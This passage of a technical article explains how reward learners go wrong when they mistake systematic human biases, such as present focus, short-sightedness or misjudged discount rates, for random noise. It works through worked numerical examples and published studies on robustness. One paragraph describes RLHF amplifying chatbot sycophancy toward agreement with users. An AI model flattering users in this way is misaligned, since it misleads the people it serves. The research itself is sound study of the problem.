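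Further training can amplify the shift. In the ideal solution, it multiplies the odds of the comforting response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Raters who share an employer and working conditions may also make the same errors at the same time. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same group, the average of their answers is about as precise as an average from 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the 3-point shift.

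Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for preferences that drift as raters spend longer on the task, especially on distressing topics. If no drift appears after researchers account for changes in topics, instructions and chatbot versions, the hypothesis becomes less plausible. Repeating questions could help, but only if the repeats come at different points in a shift. A rater who sees the same pair twice in an hour may give the same answer because they were equally tired both times.

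### When noise produces a bias

Noise and bias can be hard to separate even in a laboratory. In *Noise and Bias*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025) describe people as mixing imprecise calculation with simple rules of thumb. They developed this account partly in response to recent work suggesting that well-known biases might just be regularities in the noise.

*Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (2022) presents a model by Khaw and colleagues that shows how this could happen. A person chooses between a sure amount C and a gamble that pays X with probability p. They perceive both amounts with random error, on a logarithmic scale. An amount that seems unusually large probably seems that way partly by mistake, so the person's best guess is closer to a typical amount. The size of the correction depends on

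s = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

where σ² measures how much amounts usually vary and ν² measures the error in perceiving them. If the person tries to maximize expected money, they accept the gamble when

s × (perceived log X − perceived log C) > log(1/p)

Without noise, s = 1, and the person accepts a 50% chance of anything above 2C. If ν² is a quarter of σ², s = 0.8, and the gamble typically has to pay 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.4, times C. This person seems to dislike risk but earns as much as imprecise perception allows. Asked the same question repeatedly, the person would give varying answers, but would still choose the sure amount more often than someone who calculated exactly.

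Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, in *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, reach a similar conclusion about noise that arises later, when people compare the options. They calculated which way of perceiving amounts and probabilities would earn the most money for someone with a fixed level of noise. It exaggerates differences between small values and compresses differences between large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, taking square roots turns 0.04 and 0.09 into 0.2 and 0.3. This doubles the difference, so noise is less likely to reverse the choice. The distortion also causes some mistakes, but at the right strength it still increases earnings overall.

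They tested the theory on 200 people who chose between lotteries. Some people always received the average payout of the lottery they chose, while others had to play it. Those who received the average compressed both amounts and probabilities, as the theory predicted. Those who had to play also compressed amounts, but they followed a more familiar pattern for probabilities, giving too much weight to small ones and too little to large ones. Typical estimates of this pattern imply that people treat a 1% chance like a 4% chance and a 90% chance like a 78% chance.

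To explain the familiar pattern, Juechems and colleagues had to assume that people also want to avoid uncertainty. This makes their result less impressive, because they explain an apparent bias partly by adding a preference.

If a distortion compensates for noise, it isn't part of what the person values. A program that can compare lotteries exactly would earn the person less money if it copied the distortion. A learner that removed the distortion but kept the noise could also do worse than the person.

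### Biases created by the fitted model

Researchers can also find a bias that isn't there. Many report that people learn more from good news than from bad news about an option they chose, and more from bad news than from good news about one they rejected. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* describes this asymmetry as general across different tasks and species. The evidence comes from fitting formulas in which a person updates an estimate Q of an option's payout after each result r:

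new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α can differ between good and bad news, but it stays constant over time.

Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, fitted such a model to simulated learners that had no bias, and the fitted model still showed both biases. The learners began with no opinion about how often each of two options paid out, saw the results of both after every choice, and updated their estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs given new evidence. This is equivalent to setting α to 1/(t + 3) after t results, for good and bad news alike. The first result moves the estimate a third of the way towards what happened, and the twenty-first moves it 1/23 of the way.

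As α shrinks, new results change the learner's estimates less, so the learner switches options less often and settles on one. A model with a constant α can fit this behaviour by giving too little weight to bad results from the preferred option. If the studies of different species all fitted a constant α, they could all have found this underweighting even if it wasn't there.

In data from real people, the Bayesian model best described most participants after a penalty for extra parameters, but the most flexible biased model fitted better without the penalty. Godara therefore proposes a further test rather than concluding that people are unbiased. After many rounds with two equally good options, a biased learner should overrate one of them, while a Bayesian learner should rate both about right. The experimenter then teaches the person about a third option that pays slightly more. A biased learner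 would tend to stay with the overrated option, and a Bayesian learner would tend to switch.

### Matching the error model to the error

When experimenters know how much better A is than B, they can estimate several kinds of error at once. If d is the difference in value, one simple formula for the share of As is

P(A) = (1 − η) / (1 + exp(−β(d − b))) + η/2

Here β represents errors in close choices and η represents lapses. Neither can describe a consistent preference for the worse option, so the formula needs a bias b, which shifts the whole curve sideways. For someone who undervalues delayed rewards, b would have to grow with the size of the reward. Contamination better suits a limited share of records that have nothing to do with the person's judgement.

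With β = 1 and no lapses, a bias of 1.04 units lowers the share of As in the thousand choices to 49%. An experimenter could detect the bias by offering two equally good options, since the demonstrator would choose the immediate one 74% of the time. A learner that has only the list of choices can't run this test, because it doesn't know which options are equally good. It can estimate only d − b, which is −0.04.

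## What happens when a biased person is read as merely noisy

Suppose the demonstrator finds it hard to wait, and the delay takes 1.5 units off how valuable A seems. A is still better than B by 1 unit, but it now looks worse by 0.5. With β = 1, the demonstrator chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(0.5)) = 0.3775

or about 378 times in 1,000. A learner that expects only Boltzmann noise takes the natural logarithm of 378/622 and concludes that B is better by 0.50 units.

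This conclusion fits the list perfectly. It also predicts the demonstrator's next thousand choices, because the same bias affects them. Engineers often test a reward model by how well it predicts choices left out of training, so a model that reached this conclusion would pass.

### More data makes the learner surer

Suppose the learner considers only two possibilities, that A is better by 1 unit or that B is. With β = 1, each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of A by e, or about 2.7, and each choice of B divides them by e. After ten choices with 4 As, the odds are 7 to 1 against the truth. After 100 choices with 38 As, they are about 26 billion to 1, and after 1,000 choices they are about 10¹⁰⁶ to 1.

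A learner that estimates the size of the difference does no better. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.63 to −0.37 after 1,000 choices and from −0.51 to −0.49 after 100,000.

A program that acts on this conclusion will provide B every time. The demonstrator chose A 378 times in 1,000, and a program that ignored the data and tossed a coin would provide A about 500 times. The learner therefore does worse than both the demonstrator and the coin toss.

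*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar problem in chatbots trained on ratings from people who may prefer answers that agree with the user. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the sign of the raters' bias alone determines whether the learned reward shifts towards or away from agreement. Balancing the data between two sides of a debate does not help, because the raters favour agreement with whichever side the user takes.

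### Changing β doesn't change the sign

If the learner assumes a different β, its estimate becomes −0.5/β, which is −1 at β = 0.5, −0.25 at β = 2 and −0.05 at β = 10. The estimate is negative for every positive β. A β of −0.5 would give the right answer here, but it describes someone who tends to choose the worse option, so it would reverse the learner's conclusions about every question on which the person is unbiased. An epsilon-greedy learner also infers that B is better, and accounts for the choices of A by treating about three quarters of all choices as random.

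*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* reports the same limit in reward models trained on three biased answers for every unbiased one. With β fixed at values from 0.1 to 1, the models picked the correct answer about 2% of the time on one set of questions and 9–10% on another. When β varied by question, they picked it 68% and 49% of the time, respectively.

### How much contamination would cover the bias

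Huber's approach doesn't assume that errors cancel out, so it can allow for present focus if ε is large enough. An unbiased demonstrator would have chosen A 73.1% of the time, but the observed share, q, is 37.75%. Horowitz and Manski's upper bound on the share of As among uncontaminated records is q/(1 − ε), which reaches 73.1% when ε is about 0.48. If an adversary can choose which records to replace, the upper bound is q + ε, and an ε of about 0.35 is enough.

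| Assumed ε | Difference in value, Huber's mixture | Difference in value, chosen replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.81 to −0.32 | −0.96 to −0.09 |
| 25% | −1.59 to 0.01 | −1.92 to 0.52 |
| 40% | at most 0.53 | at most 1.25 |
| 50% | at most 1.13 | at most 1.97 |

Under Huber's mixture, if the learner allows for 20% bad data, its interval still contains only values that favor B. From about 25%, the interval includes values that favor either option, but up to 48% it still excludes the true difference of 1. Once it includes the true difference, it has no lower limit, so it also includes the possibility that the demonstrator would never choose A. With chosen replacements, the interval includes both signs at a much lower allowance, about 12%.

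A large ε can therefore stop the learner from being confidently wrong, but it can't lead the learner to the right answer. An engineer would also have little reason to choose such a large value, since textbooks put gross errors at 1–10% and 48% is close to the point at which any estimate breaks down. With ε in the textbook range, the learner is still confidently wrong.

Methods that discard suspicious records make the estimate worse. With ε = 0.1, the trimming method of Mandal and colleagues would drop the 100 records that seem least probable. Because the current estimate favors B, those records are all As, and dropping them moves the estimate from −0.50 to −0.81.

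### A bias in one kind of question

Most lists contain many different questions, and a bias may affect only some of them. Suppose the 1,000 choices cover five kinds of question, with 200 of each. A is better by 1 unit in every question, but only one kind involves a delay. Present focus then changes about 71 answers from A to B, which is 7% of the list and well within the textbook range.

The harm depends on how those 71 errors are spread across questions. If the demonstrator faced a single question 1,000 times and felt the pull of the immediate reward a fifth of the time, the share of A choices would fall from 73.1% to 66.0%, by the same arithmetic Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to stressed raters. The learner would estimate a difference of 0.66, which is too low but has the right sign. The sign would reverse only if the pull were present more than 65% of the time.

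When the same 71 errors all fall on the delayed questions, the learner gets four kinds of question right and is wrong by 1.5 units on the fifth. An overall ε of 7% gives little protection, because a learner that applies that rate to each kind of question separately still concludes that B is better by 0.21 to 0.81 units on the delayed questions, even with chosen replacements.

To be safe, the learner would have to allow for 35% bad records in each kind of question, because all the errors might fall on any one kind. The interval for the four unbiased kinds then starts at about −0.5, so the learner can't determine which option is better for those either. An engineer who knew which questions involved a delay could set a large ε for those alone, but that requires knowing something about the bias.

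### Biases as mistakes in planning

In longer tasks, a bias can affect how people plan as well as how they judge a single option. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, represented several biases as changes to the *Bellman equation*, the standard formula for planning ahead:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′) (r + γV(s′))

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. For each action a, the formula takes each situation s′ that might follow and adds the immediate reward r to the value of s′ multiplied by γ, the weight on the future. It then averages these totals, weighting each by its probability P(s′). A planner recalculates the values until they settle, then takes the best action in each situation. A bias changes one part of the formula.

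| Part of the formula | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | A Boltzmann-weighted average | Random slips |
| P(s′) | Likely outcomes seem even more likely | Illusion of control |
| P(s′) | Good outcomes seem more likely | Optimism |
| r | Large rewards count for less, and losses count more than gains | Loss aversion |
| The sum of rewards | Only the largest reward counts | Judging an experience by its peak |
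| γ | The future counts for less, or not at all after a few steps | Short-sightedness |

Chan and colleagues simulated the demonstrators because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They created 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. In each problem the demonstrator had one of 64 possible reward functions, and the learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour. The learner calculated the exact probability of each reward function using Bayes' rule, so a poor result could not come from a faulty search.

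The learner's score was its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and if all 64 possible reward functions start out equally likely, a learner that ignores the data scores log 64, or 4.16. When the learner treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, it could score worse than if it had ignored the data. Using the wrong model hurt the score more than the differences between biases did.

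In a small grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies too far ahead for them to consider. The Boltzmann learner assumes that they considered both, so it infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

Log loss makes such mistakes look especially bad because it has no upper limit. With the two possibilities in the earlier example, log loss starts at 0.69 and reaches about 244 after 1,000 biased choices, even though providing B instead of A is never more than 1 unit worse each time.

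### When a bias helps the learner

If the learner knows the bias, it can correct for it. In the example, it adds 1.5 to its estimate of −0.50 and gets the true difference of 1. After 1,000 choices, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.065, compared with 0.071 for an estimate from an unbiased person, because the difference in value can be estimated most precisely when the choices are split almost evenly between the options.

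Chan and colleagues found larger gains in their random problems, with the largest coming from strong optimism. If the learner had the correct model, every bias except loss aversion made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality for at least one strength of the bias.

Their driving simulation shows how this can happen. The learner had to decide which of four reward functions a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their reward function was, so watching them reduced the log loss by only 0.004, from 1.386. Drivers who planned three steps ahead merged in the same way unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. Watching these three-step planners reduced the loss by 0.696, about as much as ruling out two of the four reward functions.

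Perfect behaviour can hide values because the same action may be best under many reward functions. Someone who never errs chooses A over B every time, whether A is better by 1 unit or by 10. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a learner can infer nothing about the reward function from perfectly rational behaviour, but can identify it exactly from Boltzmann-rational behaviour if it knows the whole policy.

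These gains are best cases, because Chan and colleagues compared rational behaviour with the most informative strength of each bias. Many other strengths made inference worse. The most informative version of the "illusion of control" was the opposite of that illusion, since those demonstrators treated likely and unlikely outcomes as almost equally probable. The learner also always had the exact formula that generated the behaviour.

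An approximate formula may be good enough, however. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. So did a learner that modeled the demonstrator as giving less weight to later rewards when the demonstrator actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse.

In the choice between A and B, an inexact correction for bias can still help. A learner that assumes the delay takes only 1 unit off A's apparent value estimates a difference of 0.5, which is too low but has the right sign. Any guess between 0 and 3 units brings the estimate closer to the truth than assuming no bias. But correcting for a bias the person doesn't have can also introduce an error. If a patient person really prefers B by 1 unit, a learner that adds 1.5 to A's apparent value will estimate that A is better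 by 0.5.

### Fitting β to a biased person

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, are more optimistic about Boltzmann noise. They kept the Boltzmann rule but estimated β instead of assuming it. In a calibration phase, they told the person which reward function to pursue, watched the person try, and chose the β that made those attempts most probable. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward function.

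Ghosal and colleagues simulated people crossing a grid of coloured tiles, and the learner had to infer how much each of four colours was worth. It was given 20 attempts during calibration and 5 afterwards. They measured the regret from acting on the inferred values, on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means doing no better than acting at random.

Fitting β instead of assuming β = 1 reduced regret for people who were short-sighted and for people who cared mostly about the largest reward. For a person with both biases, fitting β lowered regret from 0.37 to 0.11, while a learner with the correct model of the biases reached 0.05. Fitting β brought no improvement for optimistic people. The best β for them depended heavily on which reward function they were pursuing, so a value fitted to one did not suit another. Across the tests, the learner with a fitted β often had much higher regret than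 the learner with the correct model.

A small study with seven people gave similar results. The participants had trouble demonstrating a route with the slippery controls, and fitting β helped with those demonstrations. They were nearly perfect at comparing two routes, so fitting β made little difference there. The benefit was especially large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could learn to ask for comparisons. But much of the participants' trouble probably came from the controls, and slips caused by bad controls are closer to random noise than present focus is.

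Assuming too high a β did the most damage in the simulations. Under the true reward function, a choice that falls short of the best option has a probability of at most exp(−β × the shortfall). For a shortfall of 1 unit, this is 37% at β = 1 but 0.005% at β = 10, so a learner that assumes a high β will reject the true reward function after very few mistakes. When Ghosal and colleagues assumed too low a β for people with purely random errors, the inferred values were less accurate, but the behaviour based on them was hardly worse.

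### Why both results can hold

Chan and colleagues compared the correct model of a bias with a fixed β of 10, while Ghosal and colleagues compared a fitted β with a fixed β of 1. Both found that the correct model did best. Chan and colleagues' biased demonstrators also always took the action that looked best to them, so their behaviour seemed consistent and the learner drew firm conclusions from it. Ghosal and colleagues' demonstrators made random slips on top of their biases, and the Boltzmann rule could describe those slips.

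The choice between A and B can reproduce both findings. Suppose the engineer calibrates β on a similar question, where A is known to be better by 1 unit, and the demonstrator still chooses A only 37.8% of the time. If β can't be negative, the best-fitting value is zero. The learner then treats the demonstrator's choices as uninformative and keeps its initial beliefs. If those beliefs favoured neither option, it would provide A half of the time.

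That is better than always providing B, as the learner that assumed β = 1 does, and worse than always providing A, as the learner that knows about present focus does. Fitting β helps because the learner then trusts biased choices less, but the learner still doesn't know which way to correct them.

Lower trust is most useful when the learner has other evidence. After ten choices, four of them for A, the odds against A are about 1.2 to 1 at β = 0.1, 7 to 1 at β = 1, and 500 million to 1 at β = 10. Other evidence favouring A by ten to one would reverse the conclusion at β = 0.1 or β = 1, but not at β = 10. With thousands of biased choices, even a small positive β leads to near certainty, so fitting β helps more when data is scarce. Ghosal and colleagues' learners had only five attempts to learn from after calibration.

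To correct a bias, the learner needs to know its direction, which a name such as "short-sighted" may not indicate. Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted raters who gave too little weight to the end of a robot's attempt. Lee and colleagues designed a short-sighted teacher that gives too much weight to the end, because it remembers the last moments best. Applying the correction for one of these biases to the other would make the errors worse.

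### Random and systematic errors at the same rate

Present focus changes about 354 of the 1,000 records, all from A to B, and the learner estimates −0.50. If the same number of records flipped at random, about 568 records would show A and the estimate would be 0.27. The preference for A would look much weaker than it is, but the estimate would still favor A.

Recent experiments comparing random and systematic errors at equal rates have had mixed results, partly because "systematic" refers to quite different errors in different experiments.

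Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot answers after swapping 30% of the labels. In the smaller of two models, random swaps changed which answer the model scored higher in 20% of test pairs. Swapping the labels of the clearest comparisons changed this in 23% of pairs. Swapping those of the closest comparisons changed it in 40%, close to the 44% from swapping half of all labels at random.

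Wu suggests that close comparisons do more harm because much of what a reward model learns comes from them. Random swaps mainly made the model less confident. When half of the labels were swapped, its confident correct predictions fell from 39% of the test pairs to almost none, but its confident wrong predictions did not increase. Some of the original labels were probably wrong too, since 50 people recruited online agreed with them only 56% of the time.

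Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with RIME, the method that looks for flipped labels and drops or reverses them. They flipped the same share of labels in different places. With 30% of labels wrong, the robots earned the following average rewards over five runs:

| Which comparisons had wrong labels | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
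|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Those between similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Those the reward model found closest | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Those that scored highest on a mix of both | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Patterned errors did more harm than random ones for the cheetah and the quadruped, but not for the walker, and results varied widely between runs. At an error rate of 10%, patterned errors were worse than random ones in 83% of cases across the three robots. RIME, which tries to find wrong labels, often did worse than methods that don't, perhaps because it was designed for evenly spread errors.

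But errors between similar options can be almost harmless. In another of their tests, a small AI model compared images of a cart balancing a pole and got 46% of the comparisons wrong. Training still went far better than with the same share of random errors, because most of the mistakes were between nearly identical images.

The errors in these two studies are systematic in where they occur, but they don't favour one kind of answer. Swapping the label of a close comparison counts against whichever answer was better, whereas present focus always favours the immediate reward. In Li and colleagues' study, the errors in the closest comparisons also shift to different comparisons as the reward model changes, which makes them more like an adversary's choices than a human bias.

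*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* found that random errors in ratings did less harm than consistent generosity or harshness. Raters who avoided extreme scores, squeezing a scale of 0 to 10 into 2 to 8, did the most harm because the study measured how well a program predicted the exact ratings. Squeezing the scale keeps the answers in the same order, so a program that only had to pick the best answer might have done almost as well as it would have without the bias.

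*Beyond Binary Preferences* reports the opposite ranking. Its raters used a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 to record which of two answers was better and by how much. A reward model trained on clean ratings averaged 84.3% on a standard test, and 84.6% when every rating moved one step up or down. The score fell to 80.4% when random ratings replaced a quarter of the originals, and to 75.7% when they replaced half.

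Moving a rating by one step can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The moves also had no common direction, so they mostly cancelled out, unlike a bias that always moved ratings towards the more comforting answer.

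## How sensitive inferred values are to a wrong human model

A learner with only a rough model of the demonstrator's impatience still correctly inferred that the delayed option A was better than the immediate option B. No model of human error will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a rough one is good enough in general.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) argue that inferred values usually get closer to the real ones as the human model gets closer to real behaviour. Skalse and Abate argue that very mild mistakes in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred values. Both sides have proofs, which are compatible because they measure error in different ways.

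### A tiny deviation in the worst place

Hong and colleagues represent a reward function as a list of numerical parameters, such as the value of reaching a goal. They measure the learner's error as the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones. They measure the human model's error with the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of each action's real probability divided by the probability the model gives it, averaged over the actions the person takes. The divergence is zero for a perfect model.

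Their negative theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any error model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every situation, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. Yet the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible.

An error model can be very close to a person's actual behavior and still mislead a learner, if it underestimates the probability of the recorded actions. Suppose a person can set a lever anywhere between 0 and 1, and the model implies that someone with a certain reward function would use every position equally often. We record ten positions. Around each is an interval, a billionth of the lever's range wide, that someone with that reward function is actually 1,000 times more likely to choose than the model assumes.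 Together the intervals hold only 0.001% of the probability, so the divergence between the model and the actual behavior is about 0.00006. But they make the record 10³⁰ times more probable under the true reward function than the model implies. A learner that relies on the model misses this evidence and may infer very different values.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions and be absent right next to them. The record itself would also be very unlikely. This demonstrator lands in one of the ten intervals about once in 100,000 tries, so a record made up entirely of such actions has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰.

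### When the error stays in proportion

Their positive theorem excludes such freak records by averaging over the data the demonstrator might produce:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence here is an average over the situations the person visits, so the model can be wrong elsewhere without increasing it. Because the bound applies to the squared error, the divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the guaranteed distance.

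The constant c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. So an action that becomes less likely as the parameter rises can't become more likely again as it rises further. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla wouldn't switch to vanilla if chocolate became even better.

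With unlimited data, the proof is short. The learner picks the parameters with the lowest average loss, where the loss is again minus the log-probability of each action. Because of the curvature, the loss at the true parameters exceeds this minimum by at least c/2 times the squared error. It also exceeds the lowest loss any model could reach by exactly the divergence, so c/2 times the squared error can't exceed the divergence. This argument needs the condition only for the assumed model, although Hong and colleagues impose it on the real behaviour too.

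We can apply the bound to the choice between A and B, where A's true value is 1 unit higher than B's. If the learner assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1 and knows that the two values differ by at most 2 units, c is about 0.105.

| Bias towards B | Divergence | Largest error under the bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 0.001 | 0.14 units | 0.1 units |
| 1.5 units | 0.27 | 2.3 units | 1.5 units |

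The bound shows that A is better when the bias is small, but it does not rule out a reversed preference when the bias is large, and in that case the learner does infer the reversed preference.

Strong log-concavity can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. If someone goes up, the parameter could therefore be low or high. When both explanations fit about equally well, a slight change in the error model can switch the learner's estimate from one to the other.

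Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. If a person discounts the future at a rate γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2nR|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where n is the number of actions and R the largest possible reward. The bound is proportional to the error in the discount rate, but it can be far too loose to use. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of 67. A model that gave only a 1% probability to everything the person did would have a divergence of at most 4.6.

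### Tests in grids and a lunar lander

In experiments, the errors were much smaller than these bounds would allow. Hong and colleagues first simulated people crossing three small grids with lava to avoid. A person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue to a goal worth 3, and each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Some of the simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping and headed for the goal too often, while others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. For both biases, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value.

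The other task was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the demonstrator flew. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning the game. Again, the error in the inferred position shrank as the divergence shrank.

Ten people then played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues pooled the flights and trained a single policy to imitate them. They then gave the learner a series of human models, each mixing this policy with a nearly optimal one. The learner located the pad more accurately as the imitation policy's share of the mixture increased.

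These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in two ways. The learner had to infer only one number in each task, and that number had a clear effect on behaviour. The human models also improved straight towards the policy that stood in for the ten players. A psychologist improving a model of human error doesn't know the true policy, and may fix one mistake while leaving another that had been cancelling it out.

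### Judging values by how they rank policies

Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of how wrong the inferred values are. If A is better than B by 1 unit and the learner infers 10, the error is 9 units, but a program acting on the inferred values would still provide A. If A is better by 0.05 units and the learner infers −0.05, the error is 0.1 units, but the program would provide B.

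They instead compare how two reward functions rank all possible policies by expected total reward. To compute the distance, which belongs to a family called *STARC metrics*, they remove the parts of each reward function that don't affect the ranking and rescale what remains to a standard size. The distance is 0 when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, 1 when the rankings are exactly opposite, and 0.5 between any reward function that ranks some policies above others and one under which all policies are equally good. A small distance guarantees that acting on the wrong reward function loses little true reward relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

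Their definition of robustness is strict. Suppose the learner has seen the person's whole policy and chooses any reward function that would produce it under the assumed error model. The error model is robust to a given mistake if every reward function the learner could choose this way is within a set distance of the true one, whatever the person's values are. The learner must also get this close when its error model is correct, and the model must be able to explain whatever the person does.

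### Why a wrong β does no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise will rank every policy correctly even if it has the wrong β, because the wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. This holds even if the true β depends on what the person values, as long as it is the same in every situation. Any other mistake in the error model can make the learner rank some policies wrongly.

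Under a weaker standard, the learner only has to identify the best policies. A Boltzmann learner meets this standard for any behaviour in which the best action is the most common one in every situation and every action has some chance of occurring. Epsilon-greedy behaviour satisfies both conditions. If three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, an epsilon-greedy person picks the last two equally often, so the learner finds the best option but can't rank the others. Present focus violates the first condition when it makes the demonstrator choose B more often than A. A learner that assumes perfect rationality isn't robust to any mistake, even by the weaker standard.

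The theorem on β applies to a learner that has seen the complete policy and can consider rewards of any size. Bajgar et al. and Ghosal et al. found that a wrong β did matter, but their learners saw only a few demonstrations. A wrong β can also matter if the learner has only a fixed list of candidate reward functions, because the list may not include the rescaled version of the right function.

This tolerance of scale probably extends to other smooth error models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if behaviour changes smoothly with a person's values, it must depend on the scale of those values. If shrinking all the values never changed behaviour, we could shrink any two sets of values almost to zero, where they are practically identical, so every set of values would have to produce the same behaviour. When behaviour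 does depend on scale, a learner can get the scale wrong and still get the ranking right. The argument doesn't apply to epsilon-greedy behaviour, which isn't smooth because the favoured option changes abruptly when two values cross.

### A discount rate that is off by 0.01

Mistakes about how people discount the future are much more dangerous. The reason is *potential shaping*, a way of moving reward from one time to another without changing which policies are better. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

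new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a person can take 1 unit now or choose a path with two steps, a year apart. In one version, the path gives nothing now and 2 units next year. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, meaning that a unit next year counts as 0.9 units today, this path is worth 1.8. If we set the potential Φ to −100 after the first step and zero elsewhere, the path instead loses 90 units now and gives 102 next year. At γ = 0.9 it is still worth 1.8, because 0.9 × 102 − 90 = 1.8. But if γ is slightly lower, the two versions are no longer worth the same.

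| Two-step path | Reward now | Reward next year | Value at γ = 0.90 | Value at γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher | 0 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| Investment | −90 | 102 | 1.80 | 0.78 |

Suppose the person's own values imply γ = 0.90, but the person is slightly short-sighted and acts as if it were 0.89. If the path is a voucher, the person still prefers it to 1 unit now, and a learner that assumes 0.90 is off by only 0.02. If it is an investment, the person tends to take the 1 unit. With β = 1, they choose the investment 44.5% of the time, so the learner infers that it is worse than the immediate unit by 0.22, when it is actually better by 0.8.

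A smaller mistake in the discount rate can also reverse the preference if the amounts are larger. At 0.899 instead of 0.90, an investment that costs 900 and returns 1,002 is enough. Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment where actions make a difference, no mistake in the discount rate is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. This holds for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy behaviour. The result contradicts their 2023 presumption that similar discount rates would lead to similar rankings.

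This matters in practice because engineers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and studies of how people discount the future give a wide range of estimates. Large costs and benefits that nearly cancel are also common, as when someone pays for a degree. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting, which describes people like Alice better than a constant rate does.

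Wrong assumptions about how the world works can cause the same problem. Consider a bet that wins 100 units half the time and otherwise loses 98, for an average gain of 1 unit. Someone who believes the chance of winning is 49% will value the bet at −0.98 and tend to refuse it. A learner that assumes the person knows the true odds will conclude that the person dislikes what the bet offers. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed dynamics, however small, is unsafe for some possible set of values.

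### Reversals near a tie

One of Skalse and Abate's less worrying results is that if behaviour changes smoothly with values, a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. With β = 1, a person who prefers A by 0.01 units chooses it 50.25% of the time, and a person who prefers B by the same amount chooses A 49.75% of the time. A shift of half a percentage point in how often someone chooses A therefore reverses the inferred preference.

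This is a complete reversal by Skalse and Abate's distance measure, because rescaling makes a 0.01-unit preference count as much as any other. A program that provides the wrong option still loses only 0.01 of the original units. Skalse and Abate show that ruling out very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make the rewards large while leaving the preference between policies as weak as before.

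The investment is a more serious case, because the person loses 0.8 units by taking the wrong option.

### What the two analyses count as a small error

For Hong and colleagues, a model is nearly right if it predicts behaviour well. By this standard, the learner that assumed a discount rate of 0.90 made a very small mistake about the voucher (a divergence of about 0.00004) and a large one about the investment (0.13), where it predicted that the person would invest 69% of the time instead of 44.5%. Under Skalse and Abate's theorem on discounting, the mistake is small because the assumed rate is close to the true one. An engineer usually knows only that the assumed rate is roughly right, which doesn't guarantee good predictions unless the rewards are limited. If no reward can exceed 2 units, a 0.01 error in the discount rate changes the value of a reward delayed by one year by at most 0.02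 units.

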